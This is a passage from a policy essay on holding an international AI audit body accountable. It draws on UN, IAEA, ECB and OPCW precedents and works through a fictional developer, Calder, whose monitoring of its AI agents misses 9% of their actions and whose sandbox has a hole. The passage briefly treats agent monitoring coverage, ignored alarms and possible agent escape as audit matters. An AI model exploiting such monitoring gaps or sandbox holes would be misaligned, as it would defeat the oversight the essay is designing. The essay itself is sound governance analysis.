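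Full audit reports would be harder to obtain. Host states might let a few legislators with security clearance from other countries read them at the audit body's offices, if those countries could punish leaks and accepted the same rules for everyone. The US and Chinese governments would both have to agree. Until they do, a parliament such as Kenya's could reasonably expect answers, summaries and a place in a joint group, but not the underlying evidence.

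## Who audits the auditor?

A parliament that gets only answers and summaries has to trust that somebody else has checked the audit body's work. Someone needs to check whether the body spends its money properly and follows its own rules, and also whether its technical judgements are sound. Its auditors could account for all their travel expenses, keep every file secure, and still wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

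An internal oversight office or a national audit office can examine finances and procedures if it has a right to read the files. To examine a technical judgement, a reviewer must also understand frontier models and see the evidence the auditors saw. Apart from the audit body's own staff, few people outside the developers could do that, so it matters what happens when those staff disagree with their managers.

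### How the UN opened its internal audits

The UN created its internal auditor, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), partly because of an American budget law. The act, passed in April 1994, withheld some US funding for the UN until the president certified that the UN had an independent inspector general, according to *United Nations* (Christoff 2005), testimony by a director of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The General Assembly created OIOS that July and gave its staff access to all the records they needed.

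Governments could not read most audit reports by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). OIOS sent each report to the head of the office it had audited, and to the secretary-general only if that office rejected a recommendation. Reports on the Oil-for-Food programme therefore went to Benon Sevan, who ran it. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the UN refused to give them to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). When Paul Volcker's inquiry released 58 of them in January 2005, the GAO counted 702 findings, including that UN agencies had built a health facility on a site that often flooded.

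But the auditors had never examined how headquarters oversaw the contracts for central and southern Iraq, worth almost $40 billion. Sevan's office had steered them towards projects in the field and refused to pay for a risk assessment of one of its own divisions. Together with UN management, it had also stopped them from reporting directly to the Security Council. Publishing the audits earlier would have revealed the flooded building, but not faults in contracts that nobody had audited.

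Access then widened in stages. Under the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions 48/218 B and 54/244* (2005), a resolution adopted in December 2004, any member government can request a report. The head of OIOS may edit the report, or in extraordinary circumstances withhold it, to protect confidentiality or the rights of people under investigation, but must give reasons. In 2012 OIOS proposed publishing redacted versions of reports with poor ratings, according to a United Nations document. Senior managers and governments would have had 30 days to request them before publication. The following April, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on its activities* (2013), member states ordered a trial of publication until the end of 2014 and asked for a review of its effects on the UN's reputation and on relations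 between auditors and managers. OIOS still publishes reports on its *Internal Audit Reports* page, 30 days after issue, and lists how many recommendations managers have carried out.

Congress has kept using the budget as leverage. Under a 2014 act, UN agencies could lose 15% of their American funding if they failed to protect whistleblowers, according to *State Department Now Required to Certify UN Whistleblower Program*. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives would withhold the same share from agencies that did not post regular audits online. Such pressure can work, but contributors also use it to pursue other aims. The American funding package for 2026 freezes 10% of the UN's money until the secretary of state certifies, among other things, that UN bodies are countering anti-Israel bias, The Jerusalem Post reported. An AI audit body that depended on one large contributor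 could expect similar conditions, perhaps about which developers to examine.

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) covers activities under the secretary-general's authority, so it would not automatically oversee an AI audit body. Autonomous agencies have their own auditors, and the founders of a separate organisation would have to write an oversight office into its treaty.

### What the IAEA kept from the GAO

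National audit offices can examine their country's payments to an international organisation, but they usually can't make it open its files. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives countries equipment and training for peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The United States paid about a quarter of the programme's budget, and the American auditors wanted to know whether any of the help could contribute to a weapon.

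The IAEA's safeguards department had reviewed projects for this risk since 2004. The agency kept the results from all governments and would not tell the GAO how many proposals its reviewers had found worrying. It also gave the GAO no opportunity to interview the officials who oversaw a sample of projects on nuclear safety and security. The GAO had to revise its objectives and explained why in the report.

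American laboratories had also been reviewing the proposals, but for 1,519 of the 1,565 they considered between 1998 and 2006, or 97%, they received only the title. In 2006 Iran submitted a proposal titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor", seeking help with a heavy-water reactor, a type that can produce plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's staff approved the proposal, but the Board of Governors did not, after the United States and other countries objected.

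The agency could reasonably keep a country's unfinished proposal confidential, but disclosing the number of worrying proposals seems unlikely to have done harm. An AI treaty should entitle outside auditors to such totals from the auditing body, including how many audits it abandoned and how many findings its managers changed.

The GAO learned more about its own government. It found that the State Department could document its response to only one of the 43 proposals the laboratories had raised concerns about. According to the GAO, department officials later reported that the IAEA was sending fuller information earlier. National audit offices could therefore do useful work without a new treaty by checking how their own ministries responded to the audit body's warnings.

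### The EU's auditors and the European Central Bank

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, came closer to examining substance when it tried to assess how well the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks. It needed documents showing how supervisors had reached their decisions, but the ECB withheld some. The court described three refusals in a January 2019 letter to the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *ECB's opacity restricts control of banking supervision tasks*.

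EU law limits the European Court of Auditors to examining the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management. The two institutions disagreed about how much of bank supervision that covered and who decides which documents matter. Public Finance Focus' *EU auditors demand access to European Central Bank documents* reported that the court wanted legislators to establish that it could see whatever it considered necessary. The court's president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, tried to reassure the bank by saying "We are not seeking to audit monetary policy", according to Bloomberg News' *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019).

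That August the two institutions signed a memorandum without waiting for a new law. The ECB (2019) announced that the court can obtain all the documents it needs for its audits, but that the court's staff read sensitive files about particular banks on site, in a controlled environment. The threat of legislation probably helped bring about the agreement, though the public record doesn't prove it.

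In 2023 the European Court of Auditors published an audit of how the ECB dealt with banks' bad loans, based partly on files about ten banks. It criticised the ECB for not raising capital requirements in proportion to the risks its own supervisors had identified. The court checked whether the supervisors' decisions followed from their evidence, but did not recalculate whether each bank was sound. A good auditor can make that check without knowing more about banking than the supervisors do.

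Reviewers could treat AI audits the same way. If an audit team judged the monitoring at Calder, the fictional developer, to be adequate after recording that the company had ignored half its alarms, a reviewer could ask the team why. But a reviewer using this method would miss a mistake in the evidence itself, such as a hacking test that was too easy.

### The dispute over Douma

In March 2019 the OPCW published its final report on the April 2018 attack in Douma, Syria. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), the investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, and thought the gas might have come from two cylinders found at the scene. They had no mandate to assign blame.

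That May, a website critical of Western policy on Syria published an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector, who thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, the Syrian government's opponents might have staged the scene. WikiLeaks published an internal email in November and five more documents in December. Al-Bab notes that four of these six documents concerned how an interim report was prepared in 2018. A second inspector had complained that the draft misrepresented the team's evidence.

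The OPCW's deputy head led an inquiry into the leaks with two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). They interviewed 29 people, but both inspectors, called A and B in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), refused to cooperate. Inspector A had continued his study against his team leader's instructions, enlisted university professors, and given them a USB drive containing some of the organisation's most sensitive files. Inspector B had kept discussing secret material with staff after he left the OPCW. The investigators called these breaches "deliberate and premeditated" but could not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

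The organisation also used the inquiry to defend its conclusions about Douma. Inspector A had played a minor supporting role and had not seen all the interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' assessments. Inspector B had accepted the published interim report in writing and left before most of the analysis. The final team had consulted three independent experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

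Critics objected that this answered a different question. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, argues that the inquiry did not address the substance of the leaks. Some critics had an obvious interest, including the Syrian Mission to the OPCW (2020), which sent written questions and asked the organisation to publish them. But José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, also wanted it to hear the dissenting inspectors. One of them had told a UN meeting in January 2020 that he was not a whistleblower and still held the organisation in the highest regard. He wanted science and engineering to settle the matter, according to a summary in a United Nations document (2020).

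In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have a mandate to identify those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. It examined and rejected the theory that someone had staged the attack. The evidence now favours the OPCW on the main question, although its critics point out that the organisation was again reviewing its own work. The inquiry into the leaks could not have settled the scientific dispute, because whether someone broke secrecy rules does not show whether their scientific claims were right.

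### A protected channel for dissent

The OPCW's inquiry led to more confidentiality training, annual declarations by staff and a review of the secrecy rules. None of these measures gave a dissenting inspector a better channel for submitting his calculations.

An AI audit body could let any auditor file a written dissent with a reviewer outside her chain of command. The reviewer would need the whole file, including evidence the dissenter had not seen, and perhaps two weeks to reply in writing. If Inspector A's objections had gone through such a process, the OPCW could have shown him or an agreed expert why the later evidence outweighed them, or corrected its report. The published audit should note any dissent, its subject and its outcome. Former staff should keep the right to file a dissent, because Inspector B raised his main objections to the final report after he had left.

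Filing a dissent should never count as a breach of secrecy, though giving files to a website still could. The people who investigate a leak should not be the ones who judge the dissent's technical argument. If a reviewer agreed that the body was ignoring a serious danger, the dissent would go to member governments and their cleared committees.

Dissenters also need protection from retaliation. The best practices in the 2014 American act include rules on the burden of proof and on time limits for reporting retaliation. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank often hostile to the UN, argued that many UN organisations fell short of these practices. An audit body could punish a dissenter by not renewing her contract, so its managers should have to prove they had another reason. Because international organisations are normally immune from suit in national courts, an outside tribunal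 would have to hear her case.

### Money, secondments and careers

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) shows how funding can weaken an auditor. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that OIOS could audit some UN funds and programmes only when their managers asked and paid for it. GAO's *UN Internal Oversight* (2011) reported that an independent review had judged such arrangements incompatible with professional standards. By then, the General Assembly had created a committee of outside experts to review OIOS's budgets and work plans. An AI audit body could have a similar committee.

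Developers should not pay for their own audits one at a time. A treaty could instead impose a fixed levy on every developer above the threshold and put the money in a common fund. Governments' contributions are no safer. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* reports that the UN has had a cash crisis, which its secretary-general attributed to late or missing payments, particularly from the United States. A reserve covering two years' costs would let auditors finish an investigation that a host state disliked.

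Secondments can fill posts quickly, but a seconded official may still answer to her old employer. In the 1990s the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq were largely on loan from governments. Reports in early 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq badly damaged the inspectors' credibility. The body that replaced them hired its inspectors as UN employees. An AI audit body could borrow specialists from national institutes for training or test design, while its own employees handled developers' files.

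Auditors who have worked for a developer present a similar problem, especially if they still own its shares. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that other members of the team disclose theirs. They also propose public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They don't want to exclude everyone with a financial tie, because too few qualified auditors might remain.

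Evidence of a shortage of qualified AI auditors is mostly indirect, such as the small size of the teams that reviewed OpenAI's systems and that enforce the EU's AI Act. Even the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, which needs less unusual skills, had 19% of its posts vacant in July 2011. When an auditor becomes finance chief of a company they recently audited, American law makes their old firm wait a year before auditing that company again. A year also seems a sensible minimum wait before an AI auditor joins a company they audited, but people will accept it only if they can earn a living in the meantime. The audit body could pay departing auditors for that year, which would be cheaper than deterring people from applying in the first place.

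### Three ways to check a finding

A standing inspector general could examine the audit body's conduct. The head of the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) serves a single non-renewable five-year term, and the General Assembly must approve both the appointment and any dismissal. An inspector general with similar job security could read sealed records, compare access logs with auditors' declared interests, and ask whether a host state had pressed for a softer report. The inspector general should report directly to all member governments, but would probably not be able to judge technical findings, such as whether a score of 31 out of 40 on a hacking test was alarming.

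Outside technical reviewers could check whether an AI audit body's conclusions are sound. The OPCW sends samples from an inspection to at least two approved laboratories so that one laboratory's mistake doesn't decide the case. An AI audit body could similarly give a second team the evidence from a random selection of audits, without the first team's conclusions, and publish how often the two teams disagreed. Two teams that trust the same poor test would still make the same mistake, so some reviewers should be free to design a new test.

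Developers also need a way to contest a finding, because a false accusation could drive away customers and the audit body's immunity would normally prevent them from suing it in national courts. Complaining through the host state, as companies must under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would leave a foreign-owned or politically unpopular developer dependent on a government that might not pursue its case. The ECB offers a better model. A bank can ask an Administrative Board of Review, whose members are independent of the ECB, to review a supervisory decision. The board normally gives its opinion within two months. The opinion does not bind the ECB, but the bank can still go to the EU's courts. The original decision usually stays in force in the meantime.

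For AI, two months would be too long for an urgent finding but reasonable for a dispute about a developer's general competence. Calder could challenge factual errors, unfair procedure, unsupported conclusions, and disclosure of a secret. A panel member might have two days to decide whether a disputed detail should stay secret, while governments received the warning at once. If Calder later won, the audit body would publish the correction wherever it had published the finding and send it to every government that had received the original.

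## How would one serious finding reach parliaments and the public?

Once an audit finding has passed review, someone has to decide who is told, in what order and how soon. The published proposals for an AI agency cover thresholds, chips and inspections in great detail, but contain almost no rules for telling a legislature what the inspectors found.

### What the proposals offer legislatures

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on who receives information. Its technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members may get a summary of test results, and the two powers may invite selected members to closed discussions and show them the sensitive material they need to take part. The articles on inspections, disputes, model reviews and amendments do not mention legislatures. The commentary suggests borrowing originator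 control from intelligence agreements, and acknowledges that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

The technical body's director-general could give the public detailed information only if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A gap in one company's monitoring would rarely meet that test, and either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course carries more. Regular reports to legislatures would be an obvious safeguard.

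Belfield expects national institutes to share their test results with partners in confidence and probably with the public too, after removing some details. He names two main venues, meetings of the institutes and AI summits, where the speakers are officials and ministers. Scholefield and colleagues' review of treaty proposals made since 2023 covers audits, verification and incentives but not reports to legislatures.

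The heads of AI companies have mostly focused on Washington. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body with a board made up mostly of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei prefers a US federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would presumably answer to Congress but not to other countries' parliaments.

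Parliamentarians for Global Action is an exception, because it wants legislators to scrutinise any UN framework. But its demand concerns the framework as a whole, so rules for reporting a single finding have to come from other fields.

### An invented case

Calder, the fictional developer, is using a new model internally and plans to launch it in six weeks. A treaty inspectorate audits the company against an agreed standard. Calder must monitor at least 99% of what its AI agents do, and staff must review every serious alarm within a day. The auditors conclude that Calder monitors only 91% and that staff reviewed 46 of 80 serious alarms in time. They also find a hole in the sandbox.

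Calder disputes the finding, arguing that the missing 9% took place in a sealed test environment that the standard doesn't cover. The host state's government wants the whole report kept secret because its armed forces use the same monitoring software. Kenya's health ministry uses an older Calder model in hospitals, and a Kenyan parliamentary committee asks for the file.

The audit body could follow this timetable:

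| Day | Step | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calder and the host state receive the finding | ICAO tells the country concerned first |
| 5 | Calder's reply is due | Five days in Scher and colleagues' draft; about two weeks at ICAO |
| 7 | An outside reviewer confirms, changes or withdraws the finding | The ECB's Administrative Board of Review, which takes about two months |
| 9 | A disclosure panel decides on redactions | The UN's internal auditor edits its own reports and gives reasons |
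| 10 | All member governments receive the same facts | Chemical inspections; ICAO's secure website |
| 11–12 | Cleared committees hear the finding and ask questions | The ECB's confidential talks with European legislators |
| 13 | The public learns the conclusion | The anti-torture committee's public statements; ICAO's urgent notices |
| 60, or the launch if earlier | The public learns the reasons | The PCAOB's delayed release, after at least 12 months |

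The precedents support the steps much better than they support the deadlines, most of which are far shorter than anything these organisations have managed. The argument for short deadlines is that Calder could change or launch its model before a slower procedure finished.

### From the finding to the public statement

On Day 0, a Tuesday, the lead auditor sends Calder the finding and the evidence, leaving out employees' names and secret test questions. Calder must preserve its logs and file their hashes the same day. If the auditors believed that agents could escape at any moment, they would also immediately send every member government a short warning.

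Calder has 36 hours to acknowledge the finding and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues proposed these limits for disputes between states. Because digital developments spread quickly, they halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and they thought even five days might be too long. A company's lawyers would find this deadline uncomfortable, but its engineers should be able to explain their own monitoring within a week. A request for more time would not pause the deadline.

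By day 7 a reviewer from outside the audit team has read the finding, Calder's reply and any dissent from an auditor. She rejects Calder's main argument, because the standard does cover test environments. But she raises the number of alarms reviewed in time from 46 to 49, because staff had dealt with three more by telephone.

Calder and the host state have meanwhile listed the passages they want removed, with a reason for each. One member of a standing disclosure panel rules on these requests within two days. Member states appoint the panel before any case arises, and nobody on it may work for a developer, a government or the audit team. The panel member seals a paragraph on the military's use of the software and sets a date to review that decision. She withholds the location of the sandbox hole until 30 days after Calder repairs it. She keeps the coverage figure and the alarm count in the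 report because neither would be much use to an attacker.

Host states would resist the panel more than any other part of the procedure. Nuclear and chemical inspectors cannot overrule a state's secrecy claim in this way, and governments have kept security matters out of AI treaties before. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for national-security uses and most private-sector activity to limit the effect of the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI. A compromise might leave the host state a veto over any text it had supplied.

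On the evening of day 10, a Friday, after the stock exchange that lists Calder's shares has closed, every member government receives the same two pages. They name the model and give the conclusion, Calder's objection, the deadline for repair, and any access the auditors were refused. The pages contain only what the public will read on Monday, in case they leak.

Over the weekend the audit body briefs cleared committees by secure link. Kenya's committee gets a summary of the incident log and of the decision by Calder's managers to keep the agents running, rather than the whole file. It also gets a list of the documents withheld and who objected to releasing each one. A member asks whether the model used in Kenyan hospitals has the same gap. The auditors haven't examined that model, so they promise a written answer within 30 days. The committee may then publish its verdict in one of the agreed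 phrases, for example that it was refused evidence it needed.

The one-page public statement appears on Monday, before the exchange opens, and includes Calder's objection in the company's own words. The reasons follow on day 60, or on launch day if Calder launches the new model sooner, so customers can read them before they rely on it.

### The same finding under the other two designs

Under a certifying body, the host state's regulator would audit Calder. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early proposal that cites ICAO as one of its models, describes a range of monitoring, starting with self-reported compliance. With self-reporting alone, international officials might never hear of Calder. If the certifying body checked regulators as ICAO does, it might find the case in a sample of files and declare that the host state was letting a developer operate below the standard.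 On ICAO's timetable for urgent concerns, the public would learn of this about three and a half months later.

So the case would stall before other governments heard of it. Kenya's committee could write to the certifying body, but that body probably wouldn't have Calder's logs. A treaty could require regulators to report every serious finding within ten days, but the certifying body would still depend on the regulator's account.

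In a network of national institutes, the case might stall on day 0 because Calder never submitted its model. Submission is voluntary in Britain, where a parliamentary committee called in September for an oversight body with statutory powers, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. If Calder did cooperate, the finding could reach other institutes faster than under a treaty, since the institute's director could telephone her counterparts the same afternoon. But she would need her government's permission, and perhaps Calder's.

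The other institutes might also have to take her word for the result. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to recognise its findings. They also mention regional institutes for countries that lack the expertise. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why safety assurance available to Britain and the United States should not be available to the other 191 states. A telephone call between institutes would not give those states that assurance, and Kenya's minister might learn of the finding but have no document to show parliament.

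| Question | Treaty inspectorate | Certifying body | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | International auditors | The host state's regulator | The host state's institute |
| Who decides on redactions? | An independent panel | The regulator | The host government, and Calder if its agreement says so |
| When does Kenya's government learn of it? | Day 10 | After a check of the regulator, if that check finds the case | When the host state chooses to share it |
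| Whom can Kenya's committee question? | The head of the audit body, and its own ministers | The head of the certifying body, mainly about the regulator | Its own ministers |
| Where does the case stall? | At the redactions, if the host state resists | Before notice to other governments | At access to the model, or at sharing the result |

The treaty inspectorate gives Kenya's legislators the most but is the hardest to negotiate. In the meantime, a country can demand some facts from developers directly. According to UA.News, the Australian committee that investigated OpenAI's intrusion into government websites wants developers that deploy models or agents in Australia to have reporting duties with clear deadlines. A similar Kenyan law would entitle the health ministry to reports from Calder without relying on the host state. But it would cover only incidents, and Calder's monitoring gap hasn't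 caused one yet.

### Changing one fact at a time

**The host state forbids release.** Suppose the host state rejects the panel's decision and forbids the audit body to publish even the conclusion. On day 13 the body would announce that it had finished auditing Calder and that the host state had blocked the result, and name the category of secret involved. The treaty would have to authorise this announcement in advance, because a vote like the anti-torture committee's could easily miss the deadline. The host state could still expel the auditors, but Kenya's committee would have an official document to act on and could ask the health ministry to stop buying from Calder until the result appeared.

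**Calder fixes the fault.** If Calder extends its monitoring on day 8, the statement still appears on day 13, but adds that Calder has reported a repair, which auditors will test by day 30. Anthropic showed after METR's tests that such a quick repair is realistic.

**Somebody leaks the finding.** A leak on day 6 would do more harm than one on day 11, because on day 6 a newspaper would get the location of the sandbox hole and the wrong alarm count. After the earlier leak, the audit body would confirm within hours that a preliminary finding existed and that a reviewer was checking it. The reviewer and the panel member would get one day each, and the body would publish its public statement on day 8. Calder would have to stop using the sandbox at once, because the hole could not be made secret again. After a leak on day 11, the body could publish Monday's statement early.

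**Suppose the auditors were wrong.** They had overlooked a second monitoring system, and the true coverage was 99.4%. Calder would say so by day 5, and the reviewer would correct the finding on day 7, before any other government had heard of it. A subtler mistake might emerge only on day 40, after hospitals had cancelled contracts. The audit body would send a correction to everyone who had received the finding, but some customers wouldn't return. To keep the procedure fast, member states might have to pay compensation in such cases.

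A mistake in Calder's favour would be more dangerous. If the auditors wrongly passed the model, there would be no adverse finding, so no deadline would start and no committee would receive a briefing. The error would become known only if an auditor dissented, a second team examined the evidence, or something went wrong.

### Objections to the procedure

Thirteen days is quick for an international organisation but may still be too slow. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share models up to 30 days before release, so auditors would have to reach a finding within 17 days for the public to hear of it before the launch. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems took three weeks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a US framework in which the government evaluator can't block a release and the developer may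 go ahead if the evaluator misses its deadline. If the evaluator had too few staff to finish on time, the developer could release the model before the evaluation was complete. An audit body could gain time by starting while a model was still in internal use, but only the host state could delay the launch.

Sharing the finding with more readers also makes leaks more likely. The timetable limits the damage by restricting dangerous details to the auditors, the reviewer, the panel, Calder and the host state, but it offers little protection if one of them leaks those details.

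A host state might leave the treaty to avoid an embarrassing statement. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would make the departing state give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Few governments with a leading AI industry would sign a treaty with those terms. A more modest clause could let the audit body finish and publish any audit it had begun before the state gave notice. Even 90 days would be long enough for the whole procedure if the host state honored its obligations.

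Some states might never join. Belfield says the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification agreement for biological weapons to protect its trade secrets. He also thinks an AI agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would never publish a finding about a Chinese developer, and American legislators could fairly ask why only their own companies faced public statements.

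Those legislators might also use a hearing to defend Calder, while legislators in a rival state use theirs to attack it. The audit body can give every committee the same facts and send its head to answer questions, so that individual auditors don't become targets. It can't make a hostile majority read the evidence. But partisan questions can be useful, as Congress's were in the Oil-for-Food dispute. A Kenyan legislator who wants to embarrass the health minister, for example, has a good reason to find out whether the hospital model is safe.
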